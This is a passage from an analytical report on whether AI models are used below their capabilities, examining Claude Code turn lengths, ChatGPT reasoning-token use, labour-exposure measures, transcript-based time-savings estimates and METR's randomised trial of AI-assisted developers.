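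The expectation of jumps is the weakest step. A release changes a model's ability overnight, but users don't all switch overnight. Suppose that a new model lengthens the 99.9th percentile turn from 25 to 45 minutes, and that long turns thin out so that turns of twice the length are a quarter as common. If a share w of all turns uses the new model, the 99.9th percentile for everyone together is

D = √((1 − w) × 25² + w × 45²)

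D is 31 minutes when a quarter of turns use the new model, 36 when half do, and 41 when three-quarters do. If people switch over three months, a sudden change in ability produces a smooth curve. Anthropic's chart pools all models and plots a seven-day rolling average, which smooths the curve further. Even people who switch on the first day need time to find out what the new model can do.

Product changes could produce the same curve, and Anthropic writes that Claude Code improves daily. This explanation is partly compatible with an overhang. If the same model can work for longer with better software, the software has closed an elicitation gap. But users would then have been right to keep turns short with the old software.

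*AI Agent Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis by Jellyfish Research, part of a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams, splits the longest turns by model. In its separate set of Claude Code records, the 99.9th percentile of turn length for Claude Opus 4.6 stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes. For the newer Opus 4.7, it started lower, spiked above 150 minutes during early adoption and settled near 90. These figures count idle time and come from different customers, so they aren't comparable with Anthropic's 45 minutes, but they show that combining models into one curve can hide a change in usage after a release. The newsletter Latent Space also read Anthropic's own chart as rebounding when Opus 4.6 came out. However, Opus 4.7 settled at about the same level as its predecessor, which suggests that something other than the model limited long turns after early adoption.

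Jellyfish's records also suggest that agents may not work continuously during a long turn. In a small sample, one agent had run for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build to finish, and another checked something every ten minutes without producing any output. The longest 0.1% of turns yielded about 20 times as many commits (saved changes to code) as turns below the 90th percentile. However, they lasted at least 94 minutes, compared with a median of one minute, so their output per minute was probably lower.

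Anthropic's conclusion therefore also depends on the longer turns having ended well. If a model available in October successfully did 45-minute stretches of work in January, with the same software, people had been using it for less than it could do. That would establish a minimum for its ability in October, but it wouldn't show that the model could handle even longer turns in January.

The longest turns have become somewhat shorter since mid-January. The models presumably did not become less capable, so the length of these turns can change a good deal for other reasons. Anthropic suggests two possible reasons: the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from holiday may have replaced hobby projects with more tightly defined work.

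The growth in users could easily explain the decline. Under the same assumption about how quickly turns become rarer as they get longer, doubling the number of turns by adding newcomers who never let the agent run for long would cut the 99.9th percentile from 45 minutes to 32. Anthropic's figure for comparison with outside tests is about 42 minutes. Newcomers were also joining during the autumn, when the longest turns were growing, so established users may have increased their delegation more than the pooled curve shows. This supports Anthropic's claim about growing trust. The holiday explanation is less favorable to that claim, because it would mean that part of the January peak came from projects where mistakes did little harm.

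Improvements in the models could explain the figures for Anthropic's staff without an overhang. If new models were better at hard tasks, they would succeed more often and staff would have less to correct, even if staff had always delegated exactly as much as the models could handle.

Stronger evidence comes from comparing people who use the same models. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale. An expert's instruction typically led to 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice's.

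Much of that difference seems to come from experts doing different work. With controls for model family, type of work, estimated value, month and occupation, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. That compounds to 41% over four steps, compared with a raw difference of 140%. The remaining difference is consistent with some users getting more out of a given model than others. The evidence is only moderately strong, because Claude inferred expertise from the same transcripts, and a session that goes well may make its user look more expert.

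### Why turn length is not a time horizon

Anthropic compares its 42-minute figure with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours. Anthropic points out that the two numbers measure different things, so the gap between them may not reflect a large overhang.

A time horizon measures how long a task would take a person, while turn length measures how long the agent runs. If an agent does five hours of human work in half an hour, its turn lasts 30 minutes, or an average of 7.5 minutes if the user splits the work into four instructions. Turn length also depends on how fast the model generates output. Anthropic offers a version of Opus 4.6 that generates output 2.5 times faster, which would shorten a turn spent entirely on generating text from 45 minutes to 18 with no loss of ability.

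METR's 50% is a success rate, whereas the 99.9th percentile describes how rare a turn is and includes turns that failed. METR's agents also work without human help or real consequences, while Claude Code pauses to ask for advice and its users interrupt it. Anthropic says it doesn't try to infer one measure from the other, but it still takes the two together as a sign that models do less in practice than they are able to. A better comparison would estimate how long each delegated task would take a person, which researchers have tried to do from transcripts.

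### Reasoning tokens and the typical subscriber

A month before Anthropic's study, OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) made a similar claim about ChatGPT. Its main measure is the number of reasoning tokens, the text a model generates for itself while working out an answer. Harder questions usually need more of them, so OpenAI treats the count as a sign of how deeply people use the model.

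Among ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who pay about $20 a month and all have access to reasoning models, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user. The heavier user used almost three times as many per message, so heavy users seem to send more than twice as many messages and ask for more work in each. Across more than 70 countries, subscribers in the leading countries used three times as many reasoning tokens per person as those in the lagging ones.

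Restricting the data to Plus subscribers removes differences in access but not in need. A subscriber who wants recipes and help with letters could have a small token count and still get everything she needs, while one writing a dissertation might use far more tokens. Differences in need could therefore produce the sevenfold gap even if every subscriber used every ability that was useful to them.

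The measure also counts effort rather than results. GPT-5.6 Sol's improved runs on ARC-AGI-3 used far fewer tokens, so they would look like shallower use by a token count.

OpenAI acknowledges some of these limits and calls the comparison with heavy users an imperfect proxy, because it doesn't measure the most the tools can do. To estimate that, it cites tests such as GDPval, a set of 1,320 work tasks. It reports that recent models matched industry experts on these tasks about 70% of the time. The claim of an overhang therefore still depends on test results, because the logs show only that some people use the product far more than others.

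OpenAI also warns that the restriction to Plus causes some selection bias. In a poorer country $20 is a larger share of income, so the people who pay it may be unusually intensive users. This may be why Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest average use of reasoning, ahead of many richer countries. OpenAI's own employees used 15 times as much reasoning on average as the typical subscriber, but this comparison has a similar problem. The employees know the product well, but many also do technical work that calls for a lot of reasoning.

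OpenAI has a commercial interest in the conclusion. *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) presented the report together with an expansion of OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme for governments, which Osborne heads. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that greater use would mainly benefit OpenAI, and that the figures show no causal link between reasoning tokens and productivity. OpenAI also can't see what people do with competitors' models. OpenAI's report says that 19% of active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for companies, have never used the data analysis feature, but heise online responds that those people may have no data to analyse.

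These points don't make the sevenfold figure wrong, but they make it weaker evidence of unused ability. Differences between subscribers with the same job and the same kinds of task would be much better evidence.

### Theoretical and observed exposure

In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Anthropic researchers Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) tried to measure the gap task by task across the American economy. They started from O*NET, a US database that lists the tasks in about 800 occupations. They took ratings of what language models could do from a 2023 paper by Eloundou and colleagues. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if that would require additional software, and 0 otherwise.

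To measure what people actually do, the researchers built a metric called observed exposure. A task counts as covered if it is rated feasible and appears often enough in work-related Claude traffic. Fully automated use gets full weight, and use in which Claude assists a person gets half. The researchers then average across the tasks in each occupation, weighted by the time workers spend on each task, and across groups of occupations, weighted by employment.

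In a hypothetical job, workers divide their time equally among four tasks, three of which score 1 (feasible) and one 0. Claude automates one of the feasible tasks, helps with another and is not used for the third. Theoretical exposure is 75%. Observed exposure is 37.5%, because the automated task counts for its full 25% and the assisted task for half of its 25%.

In computing and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure was 94% and observed exposure was 33%. Computer programmers had the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75%. 30% of American workers had no coverage because their tasks appeared too rarely in the data.

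Part of the difference between 94% and 33% comes from how the researchers calculate the two measures. If people used Claude as an assistant for all 94% of computing work, observed exposure would still be only 47%. Observed exposure also leaves out work that people do with other companies' models, so a programmer who uses only ChatGPT would add nothing to the 33%.

The theoretical figure is uncertain too. The 2023 ratings for unaided models assumed that a model could take in no more than 2,000 words and knew no recent facts. The ratings are judgements about time savings, so a high score doesn't mean that a model can do the task alone. Ars Technica's *How did Anthropic measure AI's "theoretical capabilities" in the job market?* (2026) notes that, at a glance, Anthropic's chart suggests models could perform at least 80% of the tasks in a wide range of occupations. 404 Media's *AI Job Loss Research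 Ignores How AI Is Utterly Destroying the Internet* reports that the columnist Christopher Mims called the theoretical figures made up, and agrees that the inputs to such studies are partly guesses.

Massenkoff and McCrory point out that 97% of observed Claude use falls on tasks rated as feasible. This suggests that the ratings are good at identifying work that people don't use Claude for. It is much weaker evidence about the tasks that are rated feasible but that nobody uses Claude for, which make up the supposed overhang.

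One of their examples is authorising drug refills and giving prescription information to pharmacies. The task has the top rating, but they have never observed Claude doing it. Law, software requirements and the need for human checks could all prevent that use, so its absence is very weak evidence that Claude can't do the task. The researchers list model limitations among the possible reasons for such gaps, but they also predict, assuming the ratings are right, that observed use will grow to cover the whole theoretical area.

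The remaining 3% of use, on tasks rated infeasible, may be more interesting for finding hidden capabilities. Some of it is probably people trying things that don't work, or Claude's traffic being matched to the wrong task, but some could reveal abilities that the raters didn't foresee in 2023. Observed exposure excludes these tasks by definition, so it can only show that people use AI for less than the theoretical amount.

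### Unreliable tools or slow institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for describing AI as a "normal technology", expect use to lag behind test results, and they don't assume this means users are making a mistake. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes a new model from the products people build with it, and both from the slower process of adapting work to those products. He argues that testing the model doesn't show whether the products are useful. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, he and Kapoor describe "speed limits" on how quickly a capability has economic effects, including the need to build products, change how organisations work and deal with regulation.

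These two explanations for low use have different implications for ability. If organisations are slow to adopt a tool, the ability exists and people will eventually use it. If the tool succeeds in tests but is too erratic for work, use will stay low until the tool improves.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks to see whether reliability had kept up with accuracy. They measured whether agents behave the same way on repeated runs, keep working despite faults and rephrased instructions, and predict when they are likely to fail. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose considerably while overall reliability improved only slightly.

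Their measure of consistent outcomes shows how the two can differ. An agent that succeeds on a task with probability p scores (2p − 1)² on it. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds 80% of the time, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two agents can both average 50% on a benchmark, one by always completing the same half of the tasks and the other by having a 50% chance of success on each. A company could give the first agent the tasks it always completes, but would have to check all of the second agent's work.

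The cost of errors matters as much as their frequency. Suppose delegating a task saves H hours, nobody checks the result, and a mistake costs L hours to put right. Delegation pays only if

(1 − p) × L < H

Delegating to an agent that succeeds 80% of the time is worthwhile only if a mistake loses less than five times the hours saved per task. If a mistake loses 20 times the hours saved, the agent needs to succeed more than 95% of the time. Checking the agent's work lowers the required success rate but uses up some of the time saved. A manager can therefore fully believe a test result and still sensibly refuse to delegate.

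This is good support for the view that tests overstate how dependably useful agents are, though two benchmarks can't represent all work, and the overall reliability score depends on how the researchers weight its parts. It doesn't show that the ability is missing, because an agent that completes a task in half its attempts can do it. Much of the overhang debate is about whether that is enough to call the ability unused.

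The argument that slow institutions hold back AI use comes largely from observers of business. Microsoft's *AI at Work* cites Ethan Mollick's argument that the main bottleneck is IT rules, cautious procedures and the habit of fitting AI into existing structures. It also cites the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's "J-curve", in which a firm's performance dips while it adapts to a new technology and improves only later. Kevin Scott, a Microsoft executive, also believes that today's models are more capable than their current uses require, but he warns against assuming that better models will bring rapid deployment everywhere. Microsoft sells AI products, so it too would prefer the bottleneck to be how its customers are organised rather than the tools.

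### Observations that would separate the explanations

Much of the evidence fits several explanations. For example, software engineering accounts for nearly half of the agent actions on Anthropic's API. This could be because programmers can test code easily, which makes an unreliable agent more tolerable, or because software firms adopt new tools quickly. Comparing tasks inside one firm would help tell these explanations apart, since the same rules and managers apply to all the tasks. If staff delegate the easily checked tasks and keep the rest, unreliability is probably the main obstacle to delegation.

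A company founded this year has no old procedures to change. If slow institutions explain low use, new firms should delegate much more than established competitors that do the same work with the same models. If new firms also delegate little after several months of trying, the limits of the tools are a more likely explanation.

Anthropic could test its argument by following a fixed group of users during a period without a new model or major product change. If their trust were growing, their turns would get longer and they would intervene less, while success held steady. A better test would be to turn on automatic approval for randomly chosen new users, on projects where they can undo any damage. The other users had been too cautious if this group finished as much good work with less supervision, but their caution was justified if the group had to discard more of its work.

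OpenAI could offer training to randomly selected typical subscribers and see how they use ChatGPT six months later. Lasting use of advanced features for work they already had would suggest they had been missing something useful. If they went back to their old habits, the simplest explanation would be that they never needed those features.

A new model that was more consistent than its predecessor but scored no higher on average would also be informative. If users who had already given the predecessor a fair trial delegated more soon after the release, unreliability had probably kept them from delegating more before, because slow organisations would take much longer to respond.

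## Transcripts: estimating how hard the delegated work was

An agent's running time is a poor guide to how much work it did. A transcript, the record of what a user asked for and what the system produced, allows a better estimate. Researchers collect real conversations or coding sessions and ask a language model, the judge, how long a skilled person would have needed to produce the same result without AI. They then measure or estimate how long the user spent with AI, and divide the time without AI by the time with it to get the time savings factor. If a report would have taken three hours without AI and took half an hour with it, the factor is six and the time saved is 83%.

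This factor differs from the model's own ability, though the two are easy to confuse. Someone who splits up the work and catches mistakes can get further with the same model, so the person and model together may be able to do more than the model alone. Time saved differs from both, because a model might do a task perfectly and still save no time if an expert does it just as fast.

### How long the work would have taken by hand

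Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) applied the method to 100,000 conversations on Claude.ai. Claude read each transcript and estimated how many hours a competent professional with the right knowledge, context and tools would need for the work. Given a second prompt, it also estimated how many minutes the user had spent. Anthropic matched the conversations to O*NET tasks and took the median estimate for each task. The tasks would have taken 1.4 hours on average without AI, and Claude cut the time by about 80%. Savings ranged from 20% for checking diagnostic images, which experts already do quickly, to about 95% for compiling information from reports.

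Anthropic checked Claude's estimates of unaided time in two ways. One was to reword the prompt, which made little difference (correlations between versions were 0.89 to 0.93), but consistent estimates can still be wrong. The other was to compare Claude's estimates with the times developers had recorded for 1,000 tickets (descriptions of jobs to be done) from open-source software projects. On a logarithmic scale, Claude's estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the recorded times, compared with 0.67 for the developers' own forecasts. Claude's estimates therefore explained about 21% of the variation, and the developers' forecasts about 45%. Claude saw only the title and description of each ticket, whereas the developers knew the code. Claude may do better on real conversations because a full transcript contains more information, but Anthropic had no recorded times to check those estimates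 against.

Correlation also doesn't measure scale, since doubling every estimate would leave it unchanged. On the tickets, Claude overestimated short tasks, underestimated long ones, and guessed too high more often than too low. The averages also depend on the method. In its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) used slightly modified prompts on a million Claude.ai conversations and estimated the average task at 3.1 hours, more than twice the earlier figure. Both samples date from autumn 2025, so people probably hadn't started delegating work twice as long. The first study took medians within tasks, which reduces the influence of a few very long jobs and may account for much of the difference.

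METR gave its judge more information. In February 2026 it reported on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff had generated that January. One model shortened the transcripts while keeping the code changes, and a second model, the judge, estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have taken to produce the successful output. METR instructed the judge to ignore failed and abandoned work, time spent setting up agents, and repairs to trivial bugs that a person wouldn't have introduced.

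METR staff supplied 34 estimates for comparison, 26 of them for their own sessions. The judge was usually within a factor of two or three of the human figure, and more often above it than below. The correlation was 0.83, which METR compares favourably with the results on Anthropic's tickets. But Anthropic compared its judge with recorded times, while METR used people's estimates of how long the work would have taken, which could be wrong even when the judge closely agreed with them.

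Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, adapted METR's method in 2026 to study the public code repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It looked at merged pull requests, which are code changes that the project had accepted. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each estimated how long one engineer would need to write each change by hand, and Epoch took the median. The three models ranked the changes almost identically, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98. However, for the typical change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest, and Epoch had no true times to check them against. METR's validation doesn't apply to these estimates, because Epoch's models read the finished code rather than the session that produced it.

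### How long people spent with AI

Anthropic's study of chats didn't measure how long users spent on their side of the work. Anthropic prompted Claude to allow for reading, thinking, and relevant work outside the conversation, but Claude couldn't see that outside work, such as a lawyer spending half an hour checking a clause it had drafted. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't account for this time and that its estimates of time saved are therefore probably too high. Randomised trials have typically found smaller savings, from 56% to below zero, although many of them used earlier models.

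Two modest errors can together remove most of an 80% saving. The average task would take 84 minutes by hand and about 17 with Claude. If the judge's estimate is double the true time, the task would take 42 minutes by hand, and the saving falls to 60%. If the estimate is right but the user spends another 20 minutes checking the result, the saving is 56%. If both errors occur, the user spends 37 minutes on a 42-minute task and saves only 12%.

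METR measured the user's time from the transcripts by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting those in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted only once, even if the person was using several sessions. Suppose someone sends a request at 10:02, reads the result closely and replies at 10:36. They spent 34 minutes, but the method counts 20. For work that would have taken three hours by hand, the factor comes out at 9 instead of 5.3. The method can also overstate the user's time, because a message that takes ten seconds to type counts as ten minutes.

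For the seven METR employees, the factors ranged from about 2.1 to 11.6, or from 1.5 to 13 after allowing for day-to-day variation. The person with the highest factor ran an average of 2.7 agents at once, including helpers that the main agents launched, while nobody else averaged more than 1.6. He wrote detailed plans and ways to check the work in advance, then opened other sessions while the agents ran, sometimes for three hours or more. A sample of seven is too small to show that this way of working caused his higher factor, but the spread makes it hard to treat the factor as a property of the model.

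He also averaged 11.3 hours a day with Claude Code. If METR divided by those hours, he was producing work each day that would have taken more than 130 hours unaided, about as much as 16 engineers produce in eight-hour days. When METR asked several staff members to estimate their own factors for a few days, every estimate was below the calculated figure. METR regards its results as a soft upper bound on the real gain.

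Epoch couldn't see how long the Codex contributors worked, so it used the length of a day as a limit. It divided the estimated hours for each change evenly among the days on which the contributor had saved work on it, then added up each person's total per day. A total above 24 hours means the person produced more than an engineer could write by hand in a day. Among 41 core contributors, the share of such days rose from 2% (two of 101) in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later. The share was about 1% in the second half of 2025, so most of the rise came in 2026.

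The 24-hour limit is less decisive than it looks. If the judges' estimates are double what they should be, a 24-hour day is really 12 hours, which is long but possible. An engineer who works for three days before saving anything would also appear to have done all the work in one day. These errors could explain some of the impossible days, but they could explain the increase only if the errors had grown. That might have happened if AI-written code has become longer or more elaborate than what people would write. Epoch treats its estimated hours as an upper bound on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

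### Whether the work succeeded

A large time saving is worth little if the result is wrong. In its study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic used a classifier to judge from each transcript whether users had achieved their goals. It counted a success as verified only if there was also concrete evidence, such as passing tests, matching saved code or the user's explicit confirmation.

Users whom Claude rated as novices at the task reached verified success in 15% of sessions and at least partial success in 77%. For users rated intermediate or above, the figures were 28–33% and 91–92%, with most of the gain coming between novice and intermediate. The comparison holds constant the kind of session, its estimated value, the month, the subject, and whether the user works in software. Expertise means knowing the task, so an accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert when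 she tells Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must follow.

The difference between the strict and loose measures is larger than the difference between novices and experts. A session in which Claude explains old code may be very useful but leave no test or saved file, so a lack of verification isn't evidence of failure. The loose measure has the opposite problem, because it counts a half-finished program as a success.

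Experts also recovered from problems more often than novices. Among sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors or repeated attempts, 15% of experts' sessions still ended in verified success, compared with 4% of novices'. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions without any code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. METR's judge tended to count a session as successful when the user left without complaining, so a similar judge would probably overrate novices' sessions the most. Transcripts also omit any time users spend doing the job by hand after giving up. If an AI attempt at a one-hour task takes six minutes but fails half the time, a user who then does the failed tasks by hand needs 36 minutes per task on average. The overall speedup is 1.7 times, although each successful transcript shows a speedup of ten times.

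How long someone has used Claude seems to matter as well as expertise. In its March 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The difference was about 3 points among people doing the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 with further controls. The longer-standing users may have learned to use Claude better. But people who tried Claude and gave up are missing from the data, so the users who stayed may be those for whom it had always worked.

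If novices do worse than experts with the same model on similar work, the novices' results understate the model's ability. The experts' sessions are a better guide, because capability means what a model can do with good instructions. But experts also notice mistakes and steer the agent around them, so part of the success is due to them. One could separate the model's contribution from the expert's corrections by giving the model only the expert's opening instruction, letting it finish alone, and comparing the result with the original session.

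Some kinds of success are almost impossible to judge from a transcript. Anthropic's January report used Claude's success ratings to estimate how much of each occupation's working day Claude could handle. The estimate for radiologists was high because interpreting diagnostic images and preparing reports had high success rates. But a conversation about a scan is unlikely to include the diagnosis that doctors eventually confirmed, so a fluent misreading could be rated a success.

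### Success against task length in real use

Anthropic's January report plots Claude's estimated success rate on each O*NET task against the estimated time a person would need unaided, producing a curve like METR's time horizon from real use. On the API, success fell from around 60% on tasks of under an hour to roughly 45% on tasks of five hours or more, and the fitted line crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, success declined more slowly, and the line would reach 50% at about 19 hours if it continued that far. METR's tests had put the 50% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used in most of the sample, at about two hours.

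METR assigns the same tasks to every model, whereas users choose what to bring. This difference could explain why these figures seem to show people getting more out of the model than tests do, the reverse of what Naam found at Google and OpenAI. Suppose a model can do 40% of the five-hour tasks in some line of work. Users have a fair sense of which ones, and hand over 80% of the tasks it can do and 20% of those it can't. The success rate in the logs would then be 73%.

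A better model may not improve the curve. If the next model can do 60% of the tasks, users may become less cautious and hand over half of the tasks it can't do. The observed success rate then falls slightly, to 71%, although the model's ability has risen by half. Anthropic warns of this effect. It means a flat curve over several releases could hide rapid progress.

Users also split tasks up and correct errors. Suppose a ten-hour job has five two-hour steps, and the model completes each step 70% of the time. Working alone, it finishes the job in only 17% of attempts. If a user spots every failure and has the model retry that step once, it finishes 62% of the time. The same model might well fail a benchmark task of the same length. Such help probably explains part of the difference between Claude.ai, where people can go back and forth, and the API, where Anthropic sees one request and one response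 at a time.

How much the user contributes depends on the product. Anthropic (2026) found in its June Economic Index report that, when the output was a blog post or article, the median chat took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt. Claude Code sessions also gave Claude more freedom to make decisions than chats did when both products were running a Sonnet model. Anthropic now considers chat transcripts an incomplete record of how people use AI because more of the work takes place in long agent sessions. A success curve from those sessions would be closer to a test of the model alone.

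The fit leaves a lot of room for error. Claude rated both the length of the tasks and its own success, and Anthropic claims only that such ratings are directionally accurate. Success on the API falls by about three percentage points for each additional hour, so if Claude overrated its success by five points, the 50% crossing would move from 3.5 hours to about two, the same as METR's figure. The Claude.ai line is flatter, so the same error would move its crossing further. The API line also starts at about 60%, so it has no 80% horizon, whereas METR's curve approaches 100% for very short tasks. In real use, even short requests can fail because they are vague or lack context, and being better at longer tasks would not fix that.

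None of these studies isolates what the model can do alone.

| Study | Evidence | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 100,000 chats | Claude's estimates of both times | Time saved on tasks users chose |
| METR, 5,305 transcripts | Judge's estimate of unaided time; windows with typed messages | Time saved, including by running agents in parallel |
| Epoch AI, Codex repository | Judges' estimates for accepted code | Output of person and model together |
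| Anthropic, 400,000 coding sessions | Classifiers for success and expertise | Ability of person and model together |
| Anthropic, success against length | Claude's ratings of length and success | Person and model on Claude.ai; closer to the model alone on the API |

### From faster tasks to faster work

Even an accurate factor applies only to the tasks people did with AI. Suppose that coding used to take 30% of someone's working time and AI makes it ten times faster. It now takes 3% of the former total, while everything else still takes 70%. The same work therefore takes 73% of the time, a gain of 1/0.73, or 1.37 times. The untouched 70% is the bottleneck. If the coding took no time at all, the gain would still be only 1.43. In general, if AI speeds up a share f of former working time by a factor k, the overall gain is

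G = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

The formula needs the share of working time that a task took before people had AI, but transcripts show only how they spend their time now. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with Claude Code, four times as fast as she would without it, and another four hours in meetings. Without AI, the same work would have taken her 20 hours, 16 of them coding, so her eight-hour day represents a gain of 2.5 times. The correct share for coding is therefore 80%. Using today's share of 50% would give a gain of only 1.6 times.

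Calling this a gain of 2.5 assumes that the extra code is worth the time it would have taken to write by hand. Suppose someone spent 30% of their time on coding before AI, still does, and now produces ten times as much code. With AI, they could do their old mix of work 1.37 times as fast. Without AI, their new mix would have taken 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 = 3.7 times as long. METR's (2026) note on task substitution shows that the true gain in value lies between two such figures, under some simplifying assumptions. In the standard economic model where people keep the same division of time, the gain would be 10 to the power of 0.3, or about 2.0. Transcripts show the new mix, so estimates based on them tend to give the highest of the three numbers.

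In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) use "Cadillac tasks" to mean work where the speed-up on new tasks greatly exceeds the gain in value. A typical example is an internal tool that would be nice to have. One METR employee reviewed eight of their own pull requests and found that about three and a half were work they wouldn't have done without AI. Those made up 47% of the estimated time all eight would have taken unaided. Cunningham (2025) guessed that similar tasks explained Anthropic's 80% saving. METR (2026) noted in an update that developers in its randomised trial also reported choosing tasks that suited AI.

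Suppose a person spends ten hours with AI on work that would have taken 50 hours without it. The apparent saving is 40 hours. But if they would never have done 47% of that work without AI, they would have spent only 26.5 hours, so they saved 16.5 hours. They also got the additional work done, though its value is uncertain.

Accounting for failures and bottlenecks also greatly reduces the economic estimates that Anthropic derives from its transcripts. Anthropic calculated that current models would add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth, taking the time savings at face value and assuming that the whole economy adopts the models within ten years. Weighting each task's saving by Claude's success rate reduced this to 1.2 points using Claude.ai data and 1.0 using API data. When Anthropic also assumed that workers can't easily substitute one task for another, the figures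 fell to 0.8 and 0.6. Kwa (2026) uses similar modelling assumptions to estimate what Anthropic's eightfold rise in code output means for its researchers, though the estimate is disputed within METR.

Work can show what a model is able to do even if nobody needed it, as a working dashboard does even if nobody would have paid for it. In one METR session, the user sent two messages asking an agent to assess 23 software tools against a specification, which the judge estimated would take 13 hours unaided. If the assessment was sound, it is better evidence of what the model can do than any average factor. But users mostly bring tasks that they expect to succeed, as METR points out, so even a very high success rate doesn't show how the model would do on the work they keep for themselves. Finding that out requires someone other than the user to choose the model's tasks.

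## Trials and surveys: what users do against what they report

In a randomised trial, users still choose what work needs doing, but chance decides which tasks they may do with AI, so those tasks shouldn't on average be easier than the others. METR ran such a trial with software developers between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported that AI made the developers slower, although they believed it had made them faster.

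### The 2025 trial

The 16 developers had contributed for an average of five years to large open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, that would take up to about two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided randomly, with equal odds, whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it.

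Studies that count lines of code can mistake wordier code for higher productivity. METR avoided this by measuring the time developers spent on tasks they had defined before the coin toss. It estimated the effect of AI with the equation

log T = α + βA + δ log F + ε

where T is the time a task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the remaining variation. The proportional change in time due to AI is e^β − 1. Including the forecast adjusts for difficulty, which mattered because the tasks with AI happened to be somewhat harder. They took 34% longer in the raw averages and 19% longer after the adjustment, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

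Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Outside economics experts had forecast a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. The developers were wrong about whether AI would help, but they had a fair idea of which tasks would be long, since their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times.

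In a post about how it presented the results, METR called the gap between belief and measurement a sturdier finding than the slowdown. One end of the confidence interval is close to zero, but even that end is 22 percentage points from what the developers believed had happened. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, said that the trial didn't fully explain the gap, according to Davison, in *Does AI really make coding faster?*

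METR's screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing output and doing nothing visible on screen. If people judge speed partly by effort, an hour of reading and waiting could feel shorter than an hour of programming. The interviews give this idea mixed support, because one developer said that working with AI felt like less effort and another noticed no difference.

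### Why the slowdown did not show a lack of ability

METR compared experts working alone with the same experts using AI. A model that can do a task can still make an expert slower. Suppose an expert needs 60 minutes for a task. Prompting the model, waiting and checking take 35 minutes, and the result is usable 40% of the time. Otherwise the expert does the work by hand. The expert then averages 35 + 0.6 × 60 = 71 minutes, 18% longer than without AI. With the same model, a newcomer who would need three hours unaided averages 143 minutes, a saving of 21%, provided they can check the result just as quickly.

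The trial's evidence fits this explanation. AI slowed developers more on the kinds of task they knew well. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. They also relied on unwritten knowledge of their projects that was hard to convey in a prompt, such as which odd-looking line kept old software working.

METR also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on real open-source tasks without a developer's help. METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports that the model's work passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, give or take 19 points. But when METR reviewed some of this work by hand, none of it was ready to merge. Common faults included missing documentation and tests. The model could often write the central part of a solution, an ability that the slowdown alone would have hidden.

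The slowdown is still some evidence that AI is limited in a narrower ability, producing work that a demanding project will accept. In a later METR study, four project maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written code changes. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that they would have rejected about half of those that passed the automated tests, after adjusting for how often they rejected code written by people. Some rejected changes had basic functional errors, so the problem wasn't only style. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's 50% time horizon was about 50 minutes when software judged the results and about eight minutes when maintainers did.

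Better elicitation might also have changed the result. In normal use, Cursor generated no more than a few thousand tokens per request, and METR didn't test more expensive methods, such as having several agents attempt a task and keeping the best result. Lack of practice is a less convincing explanation. One developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience appeared to work about 25% faster with AI. But another developer, whom AI had slowed down, later said they had misreported their experience and actually had over 100 hours. Including that developer brings the estimated speedup for experienced users to roughly zero.

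The trial also weakens the assumption that people stop using a tool that doesn't help, which is needed to infer ability from uptake. The developers were free to ignore AI whenever it slowed them down, but they kept using it, and 69% continued with Cursor after the trial. They could tell whether the code was right much more easily than whether they had saved time. Continued use by experts is therefore decent evidence that a system produces something they can work with, but weak evidence that it makes them faster.

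### The follow-up and its missing participants

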